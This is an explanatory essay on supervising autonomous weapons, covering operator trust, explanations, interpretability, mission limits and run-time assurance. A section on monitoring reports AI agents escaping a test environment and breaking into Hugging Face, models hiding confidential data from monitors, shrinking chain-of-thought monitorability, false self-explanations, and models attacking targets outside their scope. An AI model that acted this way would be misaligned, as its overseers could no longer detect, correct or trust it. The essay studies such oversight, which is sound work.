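Most pilots would assume that a stall warning stops when the aircraft is no longer stalled. Here it stopped because the stall had become so deep that the computers rejected the sensor readings as invalid, and it resumed when the co-pilot began to correct the stall. The designers had a sensible reason for rejecting such readings, since these sensors work poorly at very low speeds. But as a result, the wrong action could silence the warning, a possibility that pilots' usual mental model omits.

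The crew could see they were losing height very fast. They had no gauge for the wing's angle to the air. Their airspeed readings had been wrong for up to about a minute, which gave them reason to doubt the instruments after the readings recovered. The co-pilot at the controls said he had the impression they were going extremely fast, and the investigators thought it possible that he had mistaken the stall for flying too fast. None of the three pilots clearly identified the stall.

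Training slides from NASA distinguish between noticing that automation has failed and understanding what is wrong. The crew of the China Airlines 747 didn't notice how much the autopilot was correcting. The Air France crew knew at once that their autopilot had switched off, but never worked out what the aircraft was doing afterwards. A louder alarm might have helped the China Airlines crew, but probably not the Air France crew.

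The stall warning's strange behaviour can't explain how the emergency began. The warning was correct for its first 54 seconds of continuous sound, and lowering the nose is a standard response. There was also a procedure for unreliable airspeed, based on holding a known pitch and engine power. Other crews of similar Airbuses had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude and kept control. The two co-pilots had never practised this procedure or manual flying at high altitude, which closely fits Bainbridge's account of fading skills.

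The cockpit controls made matters worse because each pilot on an A330 has a separate sidestick, and moving one doesn't move the other. The second co-pilot therefore could not feel that his colleague was pulling back. Complexity mattered most later in the accident, after a basic mistake had taken the aircraft into conditions where its warnings became hard to interpret.

### Displays and explanations

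An operator's understanding of a machine depends partly on what the machine shows. A *display* shows its state and plans as it works, while an *explanation* gives the reasons for a particular output. The two overlap, but a gauge is more useful than an explanation to a pilot who needs to know the wing's angle to the air.

The questions Kaber and Endsley asked when they froze their game suggest that a useful display should show what is there, what it means and what will happen next. The Patriot crew had the first, as a symbol. A better display might also have shown which features of the flight path matched a missile, and that the battery lacked one set of identification codes. It could also have drawn the path a real missile would follow. This would have been particularly useful because the crew could have checked the object's actual path against it.

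Bainbridge warns that a display designed for normal conditions may hide the start of abnormal ones, and that a mass of flashing lights confuses people. She advises against making operators switch between screens to get the information for a single decision. She also speculates that a display might be too easy to read, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it. That possibility is a good reason to test displays on failures as well as on normal work.

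Computer support can make operators perform worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. In another study, by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Kaber and Endsley's students also got through fewer boxes when the computer was involved in the planning. Advice seems most likely to help when people are busy and can use it without repeating the computer's work.

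Explanations raise a further problem, because they can persuade people without informing them. Suppose that a computer makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and adding an explanation makes its operator more inclined to agree. These made-up figures show how an average can hide the danger:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 90 | 80 | 88 |
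| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions in total | 86 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 | 8 |

The operator makes more correct decisions with the explanations but accepts twice as many wrong recommendations. This would be an improvement for film suggestions but could easily be a disaster for a weapon. Any trial of explanations should therefore report separately how often operators accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

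An evaluation should also test understanding directly, since people can feel that they understand a machine when they don't. One test is to show people some explained decisions, then ask them to predict what the machine will do in new cases. Another is to plant errors and see whether people catch them. A person could do well on the first test and badly on the second. For example, someone who knows that a network labels anything with tracks a tank can predict that it will label a bulldozer a tank, but will catch the error only by looking at the picture.

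A program with written rules can print the rule it applied. For a neural network, an explanation usually comes from a separate calculation that estimates which parts of the input mattered. It might highlight the turret in a photograph, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the network would ignore a chimney of the same shape. Operators most need such explanations in unfamiliar conditions, where, Lindelauf and Meerveld warn, the explanations often get worse.

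Bainbridge argued that if operators are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a speed, that operators can follow, even if this isn't the most efficient way. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace back through the computer's steps to find where the disagreement began.

### How much an approval contributes

Scharre describes the person who authorises each attack as a natural fail-safe. How well this works depends on what the person adds to the machine's judgment. Suppose a weapon's computer flags an object as a military target, and 99% of the objects it flags are military targets. The operator has a separate camera and correctly identifies both military targets and civilian objects 80% of the time. In this case, the object looks civilian to the operator.

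Out of 10,000 flagged objects, 9,900 are targets, and 1,980 of these will look civilian to the operator. The other 100 are civilian, and 80 will look civilian. An object that looks civilian is therefore about 25 times as likely to be a target as a civilian object. An operator who only wants to be right as often as possible should approve the attack even if the object looks civilian on camera. They should refuse only if they consider hitting a civilian object more than about 25 times as bad as letting a target go.

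Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a measure. They distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties that an organisation assigns to a person, from *causal responsibility*, the person's real influence on the outcome. To measure causal responsibility, they ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains for someone who already knows everything the machine has concluded. In their model, whatever uncertainty remains must come from the human:

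responsibility = H(Z | machine) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, for example whether the weapon fires. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, which for an event with probability p is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain event has an entropy of 0. Suppose that the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and that the operator departs from its advice equally often in both directions. The weapon then fires at half of the objects, so H(Z) is 1, and the operator's responsibility depends only on how often they agree with the machine:

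| Operator agrees with the machine | Causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0% |
| 99.9% | 1% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50%, so its advice makes no difference | 100% |

As the table shows, the score differs from the share of decisions that the operator changes. Overruling one recommendation in ten gives a score of nearly 0.5, because it makes the outcome much harder to predict from the machine's advice.

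Douer and Meyer then apply the measure to an imaginary weapon. One object in five is a target. The machine and the operator each observe a different property of the object, and the operator sees the machine's classification before deciding. They use a number called d′ to describe how well each can tell targets from other objects. It is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, in standard deviations. An observer shown one object of each kind would pick out the target about 66% of the time with a d′ of 0.6 and about 98% of the time with a d′ of 3.

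If the operator is perfectly rational and wants the same things as the designers, the results depend mainly on the ratio of the machine's d′ to the operator's. The operator's responsibility falls below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as high. The operator can always overrule the machine's recommendation, but seldom has a good reason to.

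If the operator and the machine are equally capable, the operator's share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind. The share also rises if the operator values the outcomes very differently from the designers. An operator with a much stronger aversion to killing civilians might have a share of 40–50%, even with a machine three times as capable.

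Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. It may also be unfair, because an operator who could hardly have changed the outcome may take the blame for it. Their model supports this when the machine is much better informed than its operator. They also expect future weapons to "almost certainly" outperform people at telling combatants from civilians, but this forecast doesn't follow from the model.

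An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100% on this measure, so a high score does not indicate good judgment. An operator who agreed with the machine 99.9% of the time would score about 1%, even if the rare refusals prevented attacks on buses full of children. The score reflects how much a person influences the pattern of outcomes, but not how much each outcome matters. The model also leaves out time, so a person who must approve each attack gets the same score as one who can only interrupt, although the second may be too slow to interrupt anything.

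Assuming perfect rationality also overestimates operators. They may trust a machine more than they should, as the Patriot crews had learned to do, or may not know how well it performs.

Douer and Meyer find that people contribute significantly only if they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information or better judgment about what to do. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any information except what came from their own system. A working link to an air traffic controller who knew that the Tornado was returning to base might have helped them more than any amount of authority to refuse.

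## Does greater capability cost transparency?

If people can supervise a machine only when they know something it doesn't, or can see enough of its workings to catch its mistakes, an army has good reason to ask for weapons that are easy to see into. Scharre's claim that more sophisticated systems are more complex "by necessity", and can be less transparent as a result, suggests that such weapons would also be less capable. His argument can be set out in four premises:

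1. A more capable system handles more kinds of situation.
2. Handling more kinds of situation requires a more complex system.
3. A more complex system is less transparent to its operator.
4. A less transparent system is harder to predict.

The first premise is true almost by definition, since capability here means the range of tasks and conditions in which a system can succeed. That definition excludes some useful improvements, such as a bigger warhead. The warhead makes a missile more useful without giving it new situations to handle, so the argument gives no reason to expect the missile to become less transparent.

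The other premises describe tendencies, so an argument that needs all of them is less reliable than any one of them. If each of the three held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all three would hold in only about half.

There is also a risk of using "transparent" in two senses when arguing that complexity makes a system less transparent and therefore less predictable. Transparency is how far a trained operator can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A complicated mechanism mainly hides the *why*. An operator who can't see what the system will do *next* can't predict it, by definition. The argument therefore works only if operators who can't see why a system acts also can't see what it will do next.

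### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made the best-known argument that varied surroundings require a varied machine. His law of requisite variety limits how well any regulator can cancel out disturbances.

Suppose gusts of wind push a drone to the right of its path by a whole number of metres from 0 to 11, which makes twelve possible disturbances. Its autopilot has four responses, which move the drone 0, 3, 6 or 9 metres to the left. If it always picks the largest move that doesn't overshoot, a push of 7 metres leaves the drone 1 metre off its path and a push of 11 leaves it 2 metres off. The twelve disturbances lead to three outcomes, with the drone 0, 1 or 2 metres off its path.

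No other way of choosing among the four moves can reduce this number. Four responses have to cover twelve pushes, so the autopilot must use at least one of them for three or more pushes, and the same move after three different pushes leaves the drone in three different places. In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

*Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety*, an online guide to the book, also gives the law in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The twelve disturbances have a variety of 3.58 bits and the four responses have 2 bits, which leaves at least 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. Six responses would leave at least two outcomes. The autopilot would need twelve responses to return the drone to the same spot every time.

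The law holds only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the regulator responds to them in the same way. Armour breaks this condition because it stops many kinds of bullet without responding to any of them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls such passive protection buffering, and gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often. The outcomes must also differ in a way that matters. If the drone is safe anywhere within 2 metres of its path, four responses are enough.

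Ashby's law concerns how many responses a machine has, not how many parts or rules it needs to choose between them, so it doesn't show what form the extra complexity must take. An autopilot with twelve responses could use a table with twelve entries, or a shorter rule, "move left as far as the wind pushed you right", which would also work for twelve million different pushes. Some of the extra responses can also come from an operator, who adds to the variety of the whole system by taking over in strong winds.

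The short rule is possible because pushes and corrections lie on a single scale, but no such scale orders tanks, tractors and ambulances. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on AI and the law of armed conflict, argues that military needs lead designers to use machine learning for this reason. Armies want automation where communications fail, often in unmapped territory held by an enemy. Programmers can't anticipate everything a machine will meet there, and people often can't put into words how they recognise a threat. The article notes that Israel's Guardium ground vehicle drove itself only along the Gaza border, which was well mapped and fairly static.

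The second premise is therefore well supported for machines that must recognise things in unfamiliar surroundings, but much weaker for machines that only have to control a few measured quantities.

### Complex mechanisms with simple behaviour

Extra machinery can reduce what an operator needs to know. In a car without anti-lock brakes, a driver who brakes hard on a wet road may lock the wheels and lose the ability to steer, so drivers have to judge how hard to press. Anti-lock brakes add sensors and a computer that releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second, so the driver only has to press hard and steer.

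This is the reply from *abstraction*, which means describing a system by what it does and leaving out how it does it. Feedback is a common way of making such a description possible. Imagine a shed that is always as warm as the air outside, which varies between 0 and 20 degrees. Someone installs a heater that adds 9 degrees of warmth for every degree by which the shed is below 20. If the outside temperature is T, the inside temperature x is:

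x = T + 9 × (20 − x), so x = (T + 180) ÷ 10

The shed now stays between 18 and 20 degrees. Adding a sensor and a rule has made it more complex, but its temperature varies only a tenth as much as before.

If the sensor sticks at 10 degrees, however, the heater adds 90 degrees whatever the weather, unless something cuts it off. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Complexity and robustness* (2002) that much of the complexity in aircraft and living things keeps them working when conditions vary, but leaves them "robust, yet fragile". Such systems cope well with the disturbances they are built for but can fail badly under others.

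An operator can safely rely on a simple description of a machine as long as the description still holds and the machine makes it obvious when it doesn't. The crew of Air France 447 lost the first condition when their flight controls changed mode and the description no longer applied. They lost the second when the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

Because of abstraction, the third premise does not hold in general. People can predict what a complex machine will do next without understanding why it does it. Ashby apparently saw nothing strange in this. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of his book, he discussed systems that are too large to specify fully and that people must regulate without complete knowledge of them.

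### Interpretable models and accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the trade-off even for systems that learn from data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she distinguishes *interpretable* models, which people can follow directly, from black boxes that come with a separate explanation. She calls it a myth that the more accurate model must be the less interpretable one, and gives several reasons:

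- If the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.
- Many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well. If there are enough of them, some are probably simple enough for people to read.
- An explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would do the same job as the black box, and nobody would need the black box.

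The second point is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin also accepts that such models can take more computing and expert work to build.

Her criticism of explanations is easier to confirm. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes her example of a network that classified a picture of a dog. One heatmap showed which parts of the picture counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and another showed the evidence for a transverse flute. The two heatmaps were very similar, so they revealed little about why the network chose "husky". Another method is to fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one and read the simple model instead. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) notes that this produces only an approximation, which some scholars call "ersatz understanding".

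How much accuracy a readable model gives up depends on the kind of data:

- **Tables of measurements.** Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, with a simple formula based on a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their readable model added up a separate curve for each risk factor and for some pairs of factors.
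- **Images.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of pictures it was trained on.
- **Language.** Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, compared neural networks with a table of how often short sequences of words occur.
- **Control.** Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees, which are branching lists of yes-or-no questions, to imitate neural networks that played simple games.

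| Task | Readable model | Less readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again | About 67% correct | About 65% correct |
| Ranking a pneumonia patient who died above one who survived | Right about 86% of the time | Right about 85% of the time |
| Identifying 200 species of bird | Up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate | Ordinary image network |
| Predicting the next word (lower is better) | As uncertain as a choice among 68 equally likely words | As uncertain as a choice among 30 |
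| Playing a toy version of the video game Pong | A decision tree that provably never loses | The kind of network the tree imitates |

The tie in predicting arrests is weak evidence. Both methods are wrong about a third of the time, perhaps because the data contain too little information for a more complex method to use. The pneumonia result is more persuasive, and it also shows why readability is useful. Doctors could see from the curves that asthma *lowered* the model's estimate of the risk of death. In the hospitals' records, patients with asthma did better because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could therefore have killed people, even though its predictions fitted the records well.

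The bird network is only partly readable. It shows which two patches it rates as similar, but it measures similarity with learned numbers, so a person may not see the resemblance. The language comparison is old, and neural networks have improved greatly since. Even the readable method in that comparison used a table of over a billion word sequences, which a person can check one entry at a time but can't grasp as a whole.

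The decision tree for Pong received the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers, so it didn't have to find them in an image. Much of military control is similar. An autopilot, for example, receives height, speed and direction from instruments. Rudin's case is therefore strong for flight control, maintenance forecasts and anything else that starts from a few meaningful numbers. It is much weaker for a seeker that must find a vehicle in a camera image, where alternatives designed to be readable either lose accuracy or aren't fully readable.

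### Does an operator need reasons?

An operator may be able to predict what a weapon will do even if the weapon is opaque. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks explanations are useful mainly to the engineers who design and repair a system, and much less to the soldiers who use it.

His argument depends on the human's role. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. Explanations before launch would have to cover every angle, light and temperature at which the weapon might meet an object, and a list short enough to read would leave most of them out. If the human is in or on the loop, they may have only seconds to decide. A short explanation can omit whatever the machine has got wrong, while a full one might take an engineer's training to understand.

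Wood also fears that explanations could make people careless. Soldiers trained on one system might think they can handle another because it provides explanations, and commanders might treat explainability as a formality.

Wood would rather have soldiers work with a machine as a handler works with a combat dog. A handler can't read the dog's mind, but after training with it knows when it will behave and when it probably won't. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general but predict this dog's behavior less well. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog, but he doubts that a written description would help a stranger do the same.

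Wood adds the case of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 after the ship's crew mistook it for a fighter. All 290 people on board died. The ship's systems were not opaque in principle, and Wood blames the shootdown on poor teamwork between people and machines and between units.

The dog example shows that people can predict behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. But a handler can spend years with one dog, whereas a missile flies only once, and a software update can suddenly change how a drone behaves. A dog in a strange place may also hesitate in a way its handler recognises, while a neural network may give no such sign, as the fooling images showed. Wood assumes that developers will test their systems very widely and that the systems won't learn in the field. Without those assumptions, familiarity with a system is much less useful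 for predicting what it will do.

Lawyers want explanations for a different reason. The law of armed conflict bans weapons that can't distinguish military targets from civilians, and states must make sure a weapon can do this before they field it. *Algorithmic fog of war* argues that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. The article accepts that no weapon is perfectly accurate and that the law doesn't require perfect accuracy. It concludes only that *fully* opaque AI could be illegal, and recommends that developers build in some interpretability from the start. They can then find weaknesses before a weapon enters service and diagnose any fault that every copy shares.

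*AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the retired Royal Air Force lawyer William Boothby, asks ten questions about unexplainable AI. The most important for prediction is whether good test results are enough. A system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce disastrous results. For example, an engineer would reject the network that recognises tanks if they could see that it was responding to the trees around them.

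Boothby expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree, with higher thresholds where mistakes would be worse, and he doesn't conclude that the law requires an explanation every time. He suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a trust score of ten out of ten, but there is no agreed way to measure such a score. He also says that testers need a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, which nobody could supply for a complicated weapon in war. He points out that others can usually find out why a person made a mistake and learn from it, while the cause of an AI system's mistake may never be found.

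Wood and the lawyers disagree less than it seems, because Wood says explanations would benefit engineers and testers, and those are the people the lawyers most want to have them. An operator can often manage with a dependable rule about when the machine works. But someone who must judge whether the rule will hold in new conditions is much better off knowing the reason for it, as with the drone that fails in fog.

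### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers are trying to make opaque networks easier to interpret without replacing them. One tool is a *probe*, a small program that reads the numbers passing between a network's units. Engineers record these numbers during known examples of two kinds of behaviour, such as permitted and forbidden, and train the probe to tell them apart. The probe can then raise an alarm when it detects a pattern similar to those recorded during forbidden behaviour.

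According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, and other AI models then examine anything suspicious. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. In September, the system flagged another escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

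These results are for the whole monitoring system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed. The replay also tested the system on an incident that its designers already knew about. An alarm after 30 minutes would have been early enough for agents that took more than 30 hours to reach Hugging Face's systems, but it would be too late for a weapon that can empty its magazine in a few minutes.

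Other researchers try to trace how a network reaches a particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of internal steps to estimate the answer and another to work out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

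The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and understanding one short prompt could take hours. Current models are far larger. So far, this research lets engineers check some suspicions about a model, but it doesn't show an operator what the model will do next.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a *chain of thought*. People or other models can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this as a promising way to oversee AI, but warns that it is imperfect and might not last.

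AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model's chain of thought is one source of such evidence, but it had become less useful by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

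OpenAI gave a monitor different kinds of evidence and checked its verdicts against the known facts:

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Harder to monitor, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more |
| Actions and outputs only | Easier to monitor |
| Everything | Generally harder to monitor |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, or none at all, because it can do more reasoning than earlier models without writing out the steps. This leaves less to check, just as a student who multiplies 17 by 24 mentally gives a teacher only the answer.

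The improvement in the middle row is partly accidental. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures. Sol hid them subtly, for example in the first letters of lines, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous code. OpenAI concludes that Astra was no less inclined to hide the violation but was worse at doing so.

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports how often models complied when researchers told them to change their reasoning in some way. GPT-5.5 Thinking did so only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra's rate was 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning could in principle leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. The evidence was reassuring earlier in 2026, when The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could control its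 reasoning only 0.3% of the time in long chains of thought, and that one kind of training made models much worse at it. Astra's control, however, increased during training. Evidence that one generation of a system is easy to monitor may therefore not hold for the next.

Outside experts blamed a change in Astra's design. Kahn (2026) describes their alarm about "recurrent depth", which lets a model think for longer before it writes each piece of its reasoning, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains. OpenAI is confident that the design didn't cause the increase in *control*. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that some design changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing anything down, as does making the underlying model better at predicting text. The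 researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

This is the best current evidence for the third premise because it links a gain in ability directly to a loss of visible reasoning. But OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies, and many of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitor. In most of OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke fewer rules than Sol.

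More visible reasoning doesn't always help the monitor either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Nobody has published the number of records or an explanation. The reasoning may have made bad actions sound sensible, and a machine's explanation could mislead a human operator in the same way.

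These findings matter for military planning tools and for agents that choose their own steps. They have little bearing on missile seekers, which don't produce written reasoning.

### Strong, weak or a matter of cost

The trade-off between capability and transparency is weak for machines that regulate a few measured quantities. Designers can often give these machines a readable rule, or at least prove how they will behave, with little or no loss of performance. The trade-off is strong for machines that must recognise objects in open surroundings or plan freely in language, because nobody has built a fully readable system that does these jobs as well as opaque ones do. That could change, since no known principle rules out a readable system that performs equally well.

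An army can often make its systems more transparent by committing more money, time or computing power. According to the Russian business magazine *Inc.*, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power and may take longer. A headquarters planning next week's supply convoys can accept that delay, but a ship under missile attack can't. Interpretable models and thorough studies of a network's internal activity also require money and expert time.

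Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capability must not reduce scrutability. Armies will find this easiest to accept in peacetime. Boothby expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage, even if some readings of the law would forbid it.

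## Restoring predictability by limiting the machine and its mission

An army that fields an opaque weapon can still choose where, when and against which targets to use it. The owner of a robot lawnmower can't predict its path, but knows it will stay out of the flower beds as long as the boundary wire works. Similarly, an operator who can't predict each of a weapon's actions may be able to limit the possible outcomes.

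CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine with a torpedo inside, which the US Navy fielded in 1979. Anchored to the ocean floor, it would listen for submarines and release the torpedo when it detected a hostile one. Nobody could predict which submarine it would sink or when. But it ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. CNAS considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low, although this was never tested in a war with the Soviet Union.

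### Five limits

| Limit | What it bounds | What it gives up | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Which objects the weapon can meet | Targets outside the area | The machine misjudges its own position |
| Duration | How much can change after launch | Targets that appear late | The timer fails, or things change sooner |
| Type of target | What kinds of object it attacks | Enemies in ordinary vehicles | It mistakes something else for a permitted target |
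| Number of attacks | How many wrong attacks it can make | The ability to stop a large raid | Many copies each use their full allowance |
| No civilians present | Who can get hurt | Use in towns | People arrive after launch |

A smaller area contains fewer things that a weapon could mistake for a target. LOCAAS, an American flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. Suppose there is one civilian lorry per square mile, and the weapon has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a launcher. If it examines all 62, it has a 46% chance of making at least one mistake. Restricting it to 6 square miles reduces that chance to about 6% without any change to its software.

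A weapon limited to the smaller area will probably not find the launcher. If the launcher could be anywhere in the larger area, a search of 6 square miles has only about a 10% chance of covering the right place. Ten such searches would cover nearly everything, but would also raise the risk of a mistake almost back to 46%. The smaller area is an improvement only if the operator has some idea where the launcher is.

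The Pentagon tested LOCAAS successfully but never fielded it. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of mistaken attacks was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link would have let an operator check on the weapon, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack.

The longer a mission lasts, the larger the area a weapon may have to search, because a moving target can get further away. The TASM, an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s, flew to a ship's expected position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship that can sail at 30 knots may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, which is an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After a quarter of an hour, the area is about 180 square nautical miles. A faster missile arrives sooner, so it can be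 limited to a smaller search area.

A software boundary also depends on an accurate estimate of the machine's position. Suppose a commander has cleared a square of 10 by 10 kilometres, and a drone without a satellite signal drifts from its estimated position by up to 1 kilometre per hour. After two hours, it could be off by 2 kilometres, so to be sure that it stays inside the cleared square, the commander has to program a smaller one, with a margin of 2 kilometres on every side. This leaves 36 of the 100 square kilometres. On a half-hour mission, the margin would be only 500 metres, and the drone could use 81 square kilometres.

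This works only if the commander knows how large the error can get. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals may be able to shift the drone's estimate by much more than 2 kilometres, and the drone would then apply its boundary in the wrong place. A second way of finding the drone's position, such as comparing the ground with stored images, could reveal the error.

A time limit also keeps the operator's information from getting too old. An operator who has just seen an empty road can be fairly confident that it will still be empty in five minutes, but much less confident about this afternoon. Even with a five-minute limit, a bus could still turn onto the road in the third minute.

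Limits on target type work best when the type is easy to detect and rarely civilian. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army has borrowed to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are using it, but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The restriction would rule out autonomous attacks on civilian vehicles in military use, which could be a serious disadvantage against an enemy that fights mostly from pickup trucks.

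Even a tank can be the wrong target. Both armies in Ukraine use tanks of the same Soviet designs, so a program that recognises a T-72 only by its shape can't distinguish one army's from the other's. An enemy crew may also be trying to surrender.

The number of attacks is the easiest thing to limit, because a missile with one warhead can't strike twice. But operators need to know what counts as one attack. The CBU-105, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, is a single bomb that releases 40 small weapons, each of which can select its own armoured vehicle to attack. An operator who uses one of these bombs is allowing up to 40 separate target selections, although all within an area the operator has picked.

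Keeping weapons away from civilians protects people even when the recognition software is poor, and it was a large part of why CAPTOR was acceptable. On land it is the hardest of the five limits to maintain, because an operator can choose an empty area but can't keep people out of it. The limit also rules out using the weapons in most fighting in towns.

Fuel and ammunition enforce some of these limits physically. Others depend on software, and a limit that the complex software must itself follow is only as reliable as that software. In British tests, language models attacked targets outside their assigned scope, which suggests that limits that exist only as instructions can fail.

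### Run-time assurance

Engineers can instead have a separate, simpler program enforce a limit. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha explains the idea with programs that sort a list. A fast sorting program is complicated and may contain mistakes, while a slow one can be simple enough to prove correct. Sha runs the fast program first, with a time limit, and checks the result. If the list is out of order or the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

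Checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. For a list of 1,000 numbers, a computer only has to compare each number with the next, which takes 999 comparisons. The fast, complicated program could also lose or change numbers, so Sha allows it only to rearrange them. The user usually gets that program's speed and can rely on the simple program for a correct result.

A moving machine can't wait until the end to find out whether the result was good. *Run-time assurance* therefore checks each action before it is too late to recover:

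1. A complex controller, which nobody has fully verified, chooses an action.
2. A simple monitor, which engineers have verified, calculates the worst position the machine could be in after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the machine to a safe state from there.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead, and the check starts again a moment later.
5. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately.

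A robot vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second. Its backup only brakes, slowing it by 5 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the vehicle needs v² ÷ 10 metres to stop, which is 10 metres at its present speed. The monitor checks ten times a second. In the worst case, the complex controller speeds the vehicle up by 3 metres per second every second until the next check. The vehicle would then have travelled another 1.0 metres and be moving at 10.3 metres per second, from which it needs 10.6 metres to stop. The backup therefore has to take over about 11.6 metres from the wall.

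The monitor's calculation doesn't depend on why the controller is driving at a wall. It would still take one line if the controller were a neural network with a billion weights. Using such a monitor is the best practical answer to the difficulty of proving things about complex software, because engineers have to prove only that the monitor, the backup and the switch between them work correctly.

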